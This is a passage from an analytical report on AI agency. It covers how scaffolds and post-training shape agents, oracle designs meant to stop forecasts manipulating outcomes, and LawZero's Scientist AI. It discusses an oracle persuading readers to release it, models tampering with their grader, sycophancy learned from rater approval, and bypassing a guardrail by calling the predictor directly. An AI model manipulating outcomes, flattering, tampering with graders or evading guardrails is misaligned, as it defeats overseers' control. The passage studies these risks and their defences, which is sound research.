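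According to the reply, an agent trained on outcomes adapts its outputs to how people will respond, whereas the classifier should give a move the same grade whether or not anyone intends to play it. Researchers have proposed another test, which gives a model a record of its own poor performance so far. In chess, the model might get a game in which White has blundered repeatedly and have to supply White's next move. A predictor of human games should predict another blunder, but an agent trained to win should start playing well.

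Douglas accepted the ranking and agreed that proposals such as Scientist AI move away from agency, but he doubted whether the safety they offer would last in superhuman systems. Another objection is that a less agentic method might need more computing power to reach the same ability, and the extra training might bring back some agency. Nobody in the exchange had evidence of how large that effect would be.

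### What the scaffold contributes

The choice of loop can affect how well a predictor acts. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading open-source scaffolds around the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 300 real software issues from a benchmark called SWE-bench Lite. The best scaffold solved 147 issues, and the other four solved between 102 and 119. At least one scaffold solved 184 of the issues, but only 52 were solved by all five.

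Hao and colleagues interpret the 37 issues that the best scaffold missed as room for improvement in scaffolds. Some of that gap is probably chance, because a single scaffold would also solve more issues in five attempts than in one. Results from repeated runs of a single configuration also varied widely in tests by Wiedmann and colleagues. But the difference between 102 and 147 is too large to attribute to chance.

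Hao and colleagues propose having a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, read the logs of a weaker model's runs and rewrite the weaker model's scaffold. This raised GPT-5 mini's average score on 13 test sets to 66.2 without changing its weights, compared with 60.6 for the best rival method and 59.3 for a simple scaffold that asks for step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-5 mini rewrote its own scaffold, it scored lower than with human-designed scaffolds in most domains. So part of what a scaffold adds can be knowledge from whoever wrote it, including another model.

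A comparison from September 2026 shows a larger effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how OpenAI's model performed on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. Astra scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, in ARC Prize's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9%, at a cost of $19,000, in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with the reasoning setting at "none".

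The adapter appears to add memory of the model's own work, not knowledge of the games. The 37 points are therefore hard to credit to the harness alone, since a weaker model might have produced little worth storing. The result is also a problem for designs that put agency in scaffold code so that people can audit it, because the more successful harness carries forward opaque reasoning.

### What post-training contributes

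METR's time horizons roughly show how much agents have improved since Auto-GPT. In its January 2026 table, the horizon rises from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. From 2024 on, it doubled about every 89 days. Developers increasingly used reinforcement learning on long tasks in this period, but they also improved their base models and scaffolds, and METR's series doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

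Some studies isolate the effect of post-training by comparing a model before and after it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, studied reinforcement learning that rewards a model when an automatic check finds its answer correct. They sampled many answers to each problem and counted the problem as solved if any answer was right. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models they were trained from overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

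The arithmetic of repeated attempts explains how this can happen. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time looks hopeless on a single try, but over 128 tries its chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98¹²⁸ ≈ 0.92.

On this account, training mostly makes rare successes common. Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to 25 hard problems it had solved and found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them, so the successes were not just lucky guesses.

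Other work gets similar improvements without training the base model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, drew answers from a base model, favouring those it already rates as likely. On several tests of mathematics, coding and science, this nearly matched reinforcement learning and sometimes beat it. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) adjusted a base model's internal activity as it wrote and recovered about 76% of the gap to models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% of the gap to models trained on a stronger model's worked answers. The adjustments relied on signals from the trained model about *when* to use each kind of reasoning, so the base model did not make these gains alone. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) describes growing support for the view that post-training mainly activates abilities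 the base model already has. Critics of this view include *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), which argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can take a model beyond its base.

These results are mostly about questions with one answer, where a program can draw 128 attempts and keep the right one. An agent often gets only one attempt, as when it emails a client. Agents also depend on what they learned in earlier steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated the comparison with a search tool. Some questions required the model to find one fact before it could look up the next, such as a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts and five rounds of searching, the starting model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the model trained by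 reinforcement learning solved 81. Training on expert demonstrations of the same problems reduced the number to 73.

A gain of four questions is small, and more attempts might have erased it. But the trained model's lead grew with the number of attempts, whereas in Yue and colleagues' result it vanished. Zhai and colleagues found that training mainly improved how the model used the information it retrieved, and had less effect on what it searched for.

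*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared the quality of a model's next action before and after reinforcement learning, in identical situations. The trained version acted better in only 46.8% of situations in a coding task and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a grid game. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the comparison, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. In the coding task, the trained version then went on to succeed 38.5% of the time, against 22.9% for the original. Its overall advantage shrank, and on some tasks reversed, when the program allowed only a few turns.

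Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that reinforcement learning over many turns improves a model's recovery from obstacles more than it improves single decisions. Soares considered such recovery essential to long tasks. Small differences in reliability also compound. A model that takes an acceptable step 90% of the time gets through 20 steps without an error 12% of the time, whereas one at 97% does so 54% of the time. A base model may therefore be able to take each step of a long task but almost never complete the whole task.

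### Why the two are hard to separate

Some of the models called "base" in these studies had already been trained to follow instructions. Yue and colleagues used true base models for their mathematics tests, but not for coding, where they started from instruction-trained models. Zhai and colleagues use "base" for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already gone through post-training, and Hao and colleagues use it for GPT-4o. Comparisons with such models measure the effect of the latest round of training, or of the scaffold, on a model that earlier training had already made easy to direct.

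Scaffolds and post-training can also produce the same improvements. A program that samples many answers from a model and checks them gets results that would otherwise require reinforcement learning. Developers often design the two together, running multi-turn reinforcement learning inside a scaffold with particular tools and a limit on turns, so some of what the model learns may be useful only in a similar scaffold.

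A fair test would run both a base model and its post-trained version in several scaffolds. Yao and colleagues ran a small test of this kind in 2022, using PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters on HotpotQA. When they only prompted the models, ReAct came last of four methods. After they trained the models on 3,000 ReAct runs that had reached the correct answer, ReAct came first. The trained 8-billion-parameter model beat the 62-billion-parameter model prompted with any of the four methods, and the trained 62-billion-parameter model likewise beat the prompted PaLM-540B. Similar training gave much smaller benefits to methods that answered without searching.

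How much post-training helped in this experiment depended on the loop, and vice versa, so no single percentage can describe either one's contribution. The experiment also bears on proposals to keep a predictor safe by leaving out agentic post-training. Anyone who has the weights could add it later, and a scaffold around the predictor could generate the training examples.

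## Oracles designed to gain nothing from their answers

An answer can change the world even without a scaffold to turn it into actions, because people read it and act on it. This is the main difficulty with an *oracle*, an AI system whose only permitted action is to answer questions. If a trusted oracle forecasts a traffic jam on one road, drivers take another and the jam may never form. If it forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Researchers call a forecast that changes the chance of the event it predicts a *performative prediction*. Both effects matter in financial markets, and *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) considers how likely a recognised oracle's predictions would be to defeat rather than fulfil themselves.

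If developers reward an oracle for accuracy, it can score well either by describing the world better or by giving answers that make the world easier to describe.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes an AI system's forecast of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Suppose the developers score the system by Brier loss, which is the squared difference between the announced probability and the outcome (1 for a run, 0 for no run). Let *a* be the announcement and *q* the chance of a run once readers have seen it. As Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out, the expected loss has two parts:

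(*a* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first part is the forecast's error. The second is the uncertainty that remains even when the forecast is exactly right, and it shrinks as *q* approaches 0 or 1.

Suppose announcing 0.2 keeps readers calm and makes the chance of a bank run 0.2, while announcing 0.95 frightens them and makes it 0.95. Both forecasts are accurate, so the first part is zero in each case. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the calm announcement and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the alarming one. A system that chose its announcement to minimise expected loss would announce 0.95 and probably cause a run, even though its objective does not mention banks.

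Changing the scoring rule would not easily fix this. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome does best by reporting its true beliefs. Brier loss and the logarithmic score used to train language models are both proper. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when several announcements would each come true if made, any strictly proper rule favours one at the extremes.

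The announcement with the best score may also be inaccurate. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version of the bank run, announcing a probability of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 would prove accurate. But announcing that a run is certain gives the lowest expected loss on their curve, 0.054, compared with 0.09 for announcing 0.1 or 0.9. The true chance of a run is then about 0.946. For questions with two possible outcomes, they can design a scoring rule that makes this inaccuracy as small as they like if they know a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. The rule is impractical because the penalty for the same error has to be far larger at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the inaccuracy arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, but constructs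 a simple class of rules that avoids the problem in a model with audits.

Sometimes no announced forecast can be accurate. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. One type of patient dies 90% of the time without the extra care and 20% of the time with it. If the forecast is 90%, the unit gives the care and the risk falls to 20%. If the forecast is 20%, the unit withholds the care and the risk is 90%. A forecast of exactly 70% has the lowest expected Brier loss, 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, but leaves the patient without extra care. A forecast just above 70% would have an expected loss of about 0.41 and would usually save the patient's life.

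### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs that should be safe even under very pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it maximises its reward, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, which would give it the highest reward. In one design, the *counterfactual oracle*, the reward does not depend on how readers respond to the answer.

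1. A user asks about something that a machine can check later, such as whether the bank suffers a run this month.
2. The oracle gives an answer, and a random device decides whether to erase it.
3. Usually the device leaves the answer alone. The software shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
4. Occasionally, say once in 100 questions, the device erases the answer and nobody ever reads it. An automated grader waits for the outcome, compares it with a stored copy of the answer and gives the reward.

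The reward is

*R* = *I*ₑ × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *F* is the outcome, *o* the oracle's answer, *S* a proper scoring rule and *I*ₑ an indicator that equals 1 if the device erased the answer and 0 otherwise. Only unread answers can earn anything, and an unread answer can't frighten depositors. If the chance of a run without any forecast is 0.2, the expected losses look like this:

| Announcement | Loss if readers see it | Loss if nobody sees it |
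|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.7225 |

The ordinary oracle minimises the middle column and announces 0.95. The counterfactual oracle minimises the right-hand column, multiplied by the 1% chance of erasure, and announces 0.2. An answer that persuaded its readers to release the oracle would also earn it no reward, because the reward is already fixed at zero by the time anyone reads the answer.

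The device must be unpredictable, because if the oracle could tell that people were about to read its answer, every possible answer would earn zero and the reward would give it no reason to choose a useful one. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a forum post on how to build the design with machine learning, puts the random choice after the oracle has answered, so the training questions do not differ systematically from those whose answers people use.

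A counterfactual oracle's forecast can be wrong once it is published, because it describes a world in which nobody sees it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors saw a forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero for forecasts erased before investors saw them, but not for published ones. For example, a company that would have earned 6 receives a forecast of 6 and then earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate when published, since the profit would then have been 4.2 + 6.3. The counterfactual oracle doesn't push the profit up to 10.5, but its forecast is 1.8 too low.

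A forecast that turns out wrong can still be useful. If the hospital gives no extra care when it has no forecast, the counterfactual oracle predicts a 90% chance of death. The staff read the forecast and give the care, and the risk falls to 20%. But the oracle learns the 90% risk only from patients whose forecasts the device erased and who therefore went without the extra care. For the same reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure.

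The design also fails if someone responds to an erasure by asking another oracle the same question. The first oracle would then predict a world in which readers see the second one's forecast, and that forecast could cause a run. A commenter on the forum post raised a similar problem with separate organisations that each have their own oracle. If ten newspapers each independently erase 1% of their forecasts, then when one erases a forecast, the chance that the other nine have all erased theirs is 1 in 10¹⁸. Each oracle would learn almost entirely from a world that other oracles' forecasts had influenced, unless the newspapers used the same random draw to decide when to erase.

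### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *low-bandwidth oracle* lets people read every answer but limits what the answers can be. The designers list answers they believe are harmless, and the oracle picks one. The shortest useful list contains only "yes" and "no", so the oracle cannot use its answer to argue that it should be set free.

Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers protects readers from persuasive text, but it does not protect the bank, because one word from a trusted source can still start a panic. The oracle would be right with probability 0.95 if it answered "yes, there will be a run" and with probability 0.8 if it answered "no". An oracle that earns one point for a correct answer would therefore say "yes", and the run would follow.

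For this reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke also restrict the questions. The best ones have answers that do not depend on whether anyone knows them, such as which of several towns will have the most rain tomorrow. They also allow questions where publishing the answer leaves the best answer unchanged. If one company's shares will outperform the rest by a wide margin, naming that company may push its price up further, but it would have come first anyway. But if two companies are nearly level, the oracle's answer could decide which one comes first.

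The list can also help with questions whose answers are hard to grade. To find the most promising research project, a funder could fund the oracle's pick and another project chosen at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its pick turned out. But the oracle can only choose among options that people have already thought of. It could not write out Yudkowsky's DNA sequence for a cancer cure, because a list of every possible sequence would be too long.

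Splitting a long answer among several oracles brings the danger back. Suppose the designers consider any message of up to 5 bits safe, which allows 32 messages, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If nobody can check the two halves separately, both oracles' rewards depend on what happens after people read the combined message. The oracles could then get a higher reward for a dangerous 10-bit message than for the correct answer, even though each half is harmless. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the designers to settle each oracle's reward before asking the next question. A single oracle that answers many questions must likewise maximize only the reward for its current answer.

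### Making two predictors compete

Both designs have limitations, because the counterfactual oracle ignores the effect of its forecast and the low-bandwidth oracle can answer only certain questions. Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each action that people might take in response. The hospital would ask for the risk of death with extra care and without it. The staff's reaction can't falsify these forecasts, because each question already specifies the reaction.

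But the oracle can still influence which action the staff take. If it honestly reports 20% with the care and 90% without, the staff give the care and the expected Brier loss is 0.16. If it instead reports 95% with the care and 90% without, they withhold the care and the expected loss falls to 0.09, because nobody tests the false 95%. Hudson's 2025 AAAI conference paper starts from Othman and Sandholm's proof that no scoring rule for a single predictor solves this problem without favouring some outcomes over others.

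Hudson's solution is to put the same question to two or more predictors and reward each for being more accurate than the others. With two predictors, A's score is

*S*(A) = *s*(A's forecast) − *s*(B's forecast),

where *s* is an ordinary proper score, and B's score is the same number with the opposite sign. Steering people towards a predictable outcome raises both accuracy scores equally, so neither predictor gains from it.

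Suppose a decision maker wants a project to succeed. Plan 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 and plan 2 with probability 0.25. If a single predictor reports this honestly, the decision maker picks plan 1, and the predictor's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If it reports that plan 1 succeeds only 20% of the time, she picks plan 2, and its expected score rises to −0.56. Suppose instead that there are two predictors, each rewarded with its own score minus its rival's, and that the decision maker judges each plan by the more favourable forecast. If one predictor makes the false report and the other is honest, she still picks plan 1. The false report then has an expected score of −0.92 against the honest one's −0.69, a net score of −0.22. If both predictors make the false report, either could gain 0.22 by switching to the truth.

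Hudson proves that under such a rule, the decision maker takes her preferred action in every equilibrium, and the predictors report honestly about that action. For actions she does not take, they lose nothing by reporting honestly, but they may gain nothing either. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scores of this kind can have this property, and concludes that the incentive for honesty is unlikely to appear by accident.

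Hudson tested the idea on a small simulated problem with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately trained the models to account for how their forecasts affected the decision. Without competition, the models became more accurate about whichever action the decision maker took but much less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. With competition, both accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model also removed manipulation that the model had already learned, and it worked faster than training that ignored the forecasts' effects.

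The main theorems assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities, and Hudson leaves differing information and realistic environments to future work. The argument also assumes that each predictor treats its rival's forecast as fixed. If two copies of one model always gave the same false forecast, both would score zero, the same score they would get for honest forecasts.

Boeken and colleagues later proved that ordinary scoring rules can fail to reward correct forecasts even when they are conditional on the action taken. One of their remedies is to estimate the unavoidable uncertainty, *q*(1 − *q*), and subtract it from the loss. In the bank example, forecasts of 0.2 and 0.95 would then both have an expected loss of zero, so the oracle would no longer favour the run, but it would have no reason to avoid it either. The estimate requires at least two outcomes under the same forecast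 and action, which are hard to obtain for a rare event at a single bank.

Another of their remedies adds the decision maker's own utility to the forecaster's score. That might suit a human consultant, but it would make an oracle agentic in this report's sense, because training would then select its answers for the outcomes they cause.

### What training produces

These designs specify what an oracle *should* maximise, but developers can't directly install an objective in a neural network. What they get depends on how they train it.

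Ordinary training may not produce an oracle that favours the bank run. Gradient descent, the standard method, adjusts a model by calculating how the loss would change if the answer changed and the outcome stayed the same. It therefore pushes the forecast towards whatever happened and does not reward the model for changing what happened. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated training can settle on an accurate forecast without favouring the one with the lowest loss. On their bank-run curve, a model that starts at 0.5 would move down to 0.1, while one that starts at 0.7 would move up to 0.9. The second model would not have selected the panic for its score, but depositors would be harmed as much as if it had.

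Hudson lists several ways a preference for predictable outcomes could still arise. A model might learn to search through possible answers and choose the one with the best expected score. A model trained on historical data might generalise badly once its answers affect events. Selection among models could also produce the preference. If a newspaper tried ten forecasting systems and kept the one with the lowest loss, a system that happened to announce 0.95 would beat one that announced 0.2, even if gradient descent had never rewarded either for its influence.

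Erasure blocks some of these routes, because an unread answer can't affect readers in ways that training or selection would reward. It is one way to aim for the consequence invariance that LawZero wants for Scientist AI. But erasure can't guarantee what the model has learned to pursue. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* lists this as one of the design's unsolved problems, and disputes Armstrong and O'Rourke's description of their oracles as safe.

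Testing may not settle the matter, as the discussion below the post explains. A model that tries to match the true outcome and one that tries to make the grader record a low loss would behave identically in training, unless the second found a chance to tamper with the grader. Alex Turner objected that the grader is a physical system, so making it hard to hack raises the same problems as confining a dangerous AI. Others discussed whether a model's objective might come to include its rewards on later questions. One commenter expected gradient descent to remove such an objective, because sacrificing accuracy on the current question raises the current loss. Another replied that models with goals about the future might be simpler and so easier for training to find. None of them had experimental evidence.

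### Safe oracles in a loop

Some parts of these designs are architectural, since code can hide an erased answer from readers and reject any answer that is not on the list. The oracle's indifference to its readers comes from training, and holds only if training produced the intended objective. Neither architecture nor training limits what people do with an answer after they read it.

The sales manager's program, which sends the draft with the highest estimated chance of renewal, could get its estimates from a counterfactual oracle. Whenever the device erased the estimate for a draft, the program would send that draft anyway, so that the grader had an outcome to check. These emails would be a small randomised experiment, which would help correct errors caused by gaps in the salespeople's records. The oracle's design would therefore make the program better at getting renewals, even though the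 oracle would gain nothing from them.

A low-bandwidth oracle would also work, at least mechanically. The program could ask it which of two drafts is more likely to succeed, and find the best of ten with nine such questions. Doing this daily for 20 days would take 180 one-bit answers, far more than the 5 bits in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example. The program would also break their rule that each reward be settled before the next question, since nobody would learn how the unsent drafts would have done. The list of permitted answers can't enforce that rule, because it restricts what each answer can be, not how many questions the program asks.

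Hudson's method assumes such a program from the start. Its decision maker compares the forecasts for every available action and takes the action whose forecast she likes best. A few lines of code could do this for her. Competition between the predictors keeps their preferences from influencing her decision, so the resulting agent pursues her goal more faithfully, whatever that goal is.

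## How Scientist AI is meant to predict without pursuing goals

Armstrong and O'Rorke assumed that their oracle would already be maximising a reward, whereas LawZero wants to stop preferences from forming. Bengio and colleagues contrast their design with earlier attempts to contain a finished superintelligence. They would confine the AI during training, and they expect that preferences would then be very unlikely to emerge.

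### Where unspecified goals come from

The design is based on an explanation of how current models acquire goals. Bengio and colleagues use the term *implicit agency* for goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and that may not be visible in the system's stated outputs. They attribute it to both stages of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate text by people who were trying to persuade, sell or keep a job. Bengio argues in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) that the model picks up the writers' goals along with the patterns in their text. The second stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers to checkable problems, completed tasks and replies that human raters approve of. Nobody spells out which replies deserve approval, so a model can earn it by flattery. After training, the model no longer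 receives rewards but still behaves as if it did.

Bengio offers these explanations as hypotheses, and the one about rewards is easier to accept. If raters prefer flattering replies, training selects replies for their effect on the rater, which is agency in this report's sense. The explanation about imitation is less clear, because a model that only predicts human text need not have goals itself. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, agentic behaviour appears when someone samples text from the model, because the people it imitates are agents. ReAct relied on this behaviour. LawZero therefore needs a model that can predict what people would say without giving their words as its own answer.

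### From the 2025 plan to the 2026 design

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025) proposed a system with two parts. A *world model* would generate causal theories to explain a set of observations. An *inference machine* would weigh those theories by their probability and use them to estimate how likely an answer *Y* is, given a question *X*.

In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described a *generator*, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an *estimator*, which assigns probabilities to them. Bengio and colleagues' July 2026 paper calls these the Explainer and the Predictor, and specifies the code around them in more detail. In the 2025 plan, the world model supplied the weighted theories behind every answer, whereas the generator only proposes what the estimator should evaluate. LawZero can therefore concentrate on keeping the estimator neutral.

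Suppose a user asks how likely it is that compound C lowers blood pressure. The sources are the manufacturer's press release saying it does, forty blog posts that repeat the press release, and the readings from one clinical trial.

### Contextualisation

An ordinary language model trained on these sources would learn to write "lowers blood pressure" after "compound C" because the sources do so dozens of times. *Contextualisation* rewrites the sources before training to attribute each claim to whoever made it. The press release becomes "The manufacturer stated on 3 May that compound C lowers blood pressure". Even a false claim, such as "The Sun circles the Earth", becomes a true statement when rewritten as "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun circles the Earth", and a model can learn something about Ptolemy from it.

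Bengio and colleagues call such a record a *communication act*. *Factual syntax* states something without attributing it to a speaker. They reserve it for direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs, proven statements, and hypotheses whose truth the model has to estimate. The trial's blood pressure readings would be measurements, but the researchers' conclusion that C works would be another communication act. The model would learn about bloggers from the forty blog posts, but very little about C.

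This is a training-based limit, because it changes what the model learns from, not the network's structure. It also depends on correct labelling. If the process recorded the press release as a measurement, the model would learn the manufacturer's claim as a fact. Bengio and colleagues list the requirements that contextualisation must meet but do not provide an algorithm for it.

### Hidden truth variables

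None of these records states whether C actually works. The design treats "compound C lowers blood pressure" as a hidden variable, whose probability the model has to infer from everything it can explain. The training target is

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ),

where *y* is the statement, *x* the context of the question, *D*ₙ the contextualised data and *P*₀ a prior that favours simple causal models.

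Suppose the prior probability that C works is 0.10. The manufacturer would make its claim 95% of the time if C worked and 80% of the time if it did not, so the claim multiplies the odds of 1 to 9 by 0.95/0.80 and raises the probability only to 0.12. Blog posts that copied the press release don't change it. If the trial's readings are 12 times as likely when C works as when it doesn't, they raise the probability to 0.61. A model that imitated the sources would produce text that sounded much more certain.

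During training, whenever a record contains someone's claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among the possible explanations for the record. This gives the Predictor practice with factual syntax even on subjects with few direct measurements. Bengio and colleagues expect hidden facts to be central to the best explanations, because a single fact can account for records from many sources. They present this as an assumption to be tested.

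*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness (saying what is true) from honesty (saying what one believes). Developers can reward true answers where they can check them, but a model trained this way may still be dishonest in situations unlike its training. Scientist AI faces a version of this problem because its most valuable answers would be about things nobody has measured.

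Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor uses its stated reasoning to make predictions, so training penalises explanations that do not support their conclusions. They concede that this does not fully solve the problem, because a network might contain beliefs that do not appear in its stated reasoning. The limit imposed by the hidden variables therefore also depends on training and is hard to verify.

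### The estimator and the generator

The Predictor returns a number between 0 and 1 and keeps no memory between queries. The architecture enforces both limits whatever the network has learned, but whether the number is neutral depends on training. LawZero's design therefore starts from random weights, which are very unlikely to encode a coherent goal, rather than from a language model that has already learned to imitate people.

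The Predictor can answer directly, which Bengio and colleagues compare to fast, intuitive thinking, or it can average over statements that the Explainer suggests. Suppose its direct answer about C is 0.75. The Explainer then suggests that the trial's participants may also have cut down on salt. The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.3. It puts the chance that C works at 0.2 if they did and 0.79 if they did not. The average is

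0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.79 ≈ 0.61.

The user would receive this number and could also see the statement about salt as part of the explanation.

Fornasiere and colleagues say the Explainer, which generates arguments, need not meet the same safety standard as the Predictor, which evaluates them. The Explainer may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the Predictor evaluates them neutrally. They compare this to proof systems in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks a powerful, untrusted prover. The separation is an architectural limit, because the software lets the Explainer affect an answer only through statements that the Predictor scores.

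But the Explainer still chooses which statements the Predictor scores. If the Predictor's probabilities were perfectly consistent, this would not matter, because averaging over any statement would give the same result as the direct answer. A real network is inconsistent, which is why the Explainer is useful and also why its choices can change the answer. If the Explainer had never mentioned salt, the user might have received an answer of 0.75. Averaging over several sets of suggestions would help, unless the Explainer left out the same thing every time.

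### Consequence invariance

Contextualisation deals with goals that a model might pick up from human text, and *consequence invariance* with goals that it might learn from the results of its own answers. Consequence invariance requires that nothing in the training objective, the network updates or the choice between saved versions favours a Predictor because of the effects its answers would have. In the example, training compares the Predictor's answer with what the existing data imply about C, regardless of whether patients buy C after reading the answer.

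This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and the newspaper's method of keeping whichever forecasting system had the lowest loss on its published forecasts. LawZero may add later events to the data set for a future training run, but only as ordinary records. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the consequences of actions, including the release of its own answers.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. It considers ways of swapping possible futures that leave the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, and requires training to treat the swapped futures alike. In one of their examples, a value *z* moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecasts influence its direction. Left and right are mirror images, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must satisfy

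*Q*(right | *z*) = 1 − *Q*(right | −*z*).

If the Predictor gives a step to the right a probability of 0.7 at *z* = 3, it must give a step to the right a probability of 0.3 at *z* = −3. A Predictor that steered the value towards 5 would have to give a step to the right a probability above 0.5 at both points, which violates the condition. Steering towards 0 would not violate it, because 0 is its own mirror image.

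The protection is therefore limited by the available symmetries, and Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how many exist in realistic cases. They also say that the formal requirement is hard to test or certify from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relationship to the informal rule needs more work. For now, consequence invariance is a training-based limit that an outsider would have to verify by inspecting the training process.

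### The scaffold and its guardrail

The last part of the design is a scaffold that decides whether to release an answer. It uses the Predictor as a *guardrail*, which estimates how much the release would raise the chance of some harmful event *H* that people have specified in advance. The measure is

Δ = logit *Q*(*H* | do(release the answer)) − logit *Q*(*H* | do(withhold it)),

where logit *p* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If Δ reaches a threshold *α*, the scaffold withholds the answer.

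Suppose *H* is serious injury to a patient and *α* is 0.5. If releasing the answer of 0.61 for compound C raises the chance of injury from 0.0010 to 0.0012, because a few readers stop taking their prescribed medicine, then Δ is about 0.18. This is below *α*, so the user gets the answer. If answering a question about combining C with another drug would raise the chance from 0.001 to 0.01, then Δ is about 2.3, which is above *α*, and the user gets no answer.

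The guardrail is an architectural limit on the system that LawZero would run, since the code can block any answer. Its accuracy depends on training, because it will let harmful answers through if the Predictor underestimates their harm. Someone with direct access to the Predictor could also bypass the guardrail by building a new scaffold that calls the Predictor without the check.

The guardrail makes the whole system slightly agentic because it chooses outputs based on their effects. Bengio and colleagues accept this because the criterion is explicit and people can audit it. They also note that if the scaffold calls an untrusted agent as well, the system may be agentic even when the Predictor is not.

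### What users may ask

LawZero concedes that scaffolding or further training can easily give a text predictor goals, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledged a similar danger for Scientist AI. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, act on the answers and feed back the results. This could even happen inadvertently. The paper proposed guardrails against it but said that technical solutions alone would not be enough, and also called for legislation and international treaties.

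Fornasiere and colleagues therefore say that access to Scientist AI will need to be restricted and regulated. They are optimistic that a public version could be safe if users could ask questions only in "fact mode", which uses factual syntax, and could not ask about the behaviour of agents. For example, users could not ask what an expert chemist would do in their position to synthesise LSD. A second instance of Scientist AI would screen out such questions, along with others whose answers were likely to cause significant harm.

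The ban on questions about agents matters because an accurate answer to such a question can be used directly as a policy. The Predictor needs no goal of its own to tell the sales manager correctly what an expert salesperson would do next. But a program that repeatedly asked this question and carried out each answer would pursue the client much as the expert would.

Fact mode also blocks a way of using the Predictor to imitate human text. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor could, in principle, reproduce the next-word predictions of an ordinary language model. A program would ask how likely each possible next word is in a document that begins "The saleswoman wrote to her client", pick one, add it to the text and repeat. They present this as evidence that their design loses none of a language model's expressive power. But someone with unrestricted access could use the same procedure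 to rebuild the imitator that contextualisation was supposed to avoid.

Both rules are deployment limits that apply to LawZero's public interface, so they would not bind someone who obtained the model itself. LawZero's plan therefore relies on rules of use, as well as architecture and training, to keep Scientist AI from becoming part of an agent.

It is also unclear how much the second rule would forbid. Taken literally, it would bar the email program, because all of its questions are about whether a client will renew. It would also bar some of the forecasts people would most want, such as who will win an election, how markets will move and whether patients will take their medicine. A narrower rule against asking what someone would do in the user's position would permit those forecasts, but it would also permit the email program.

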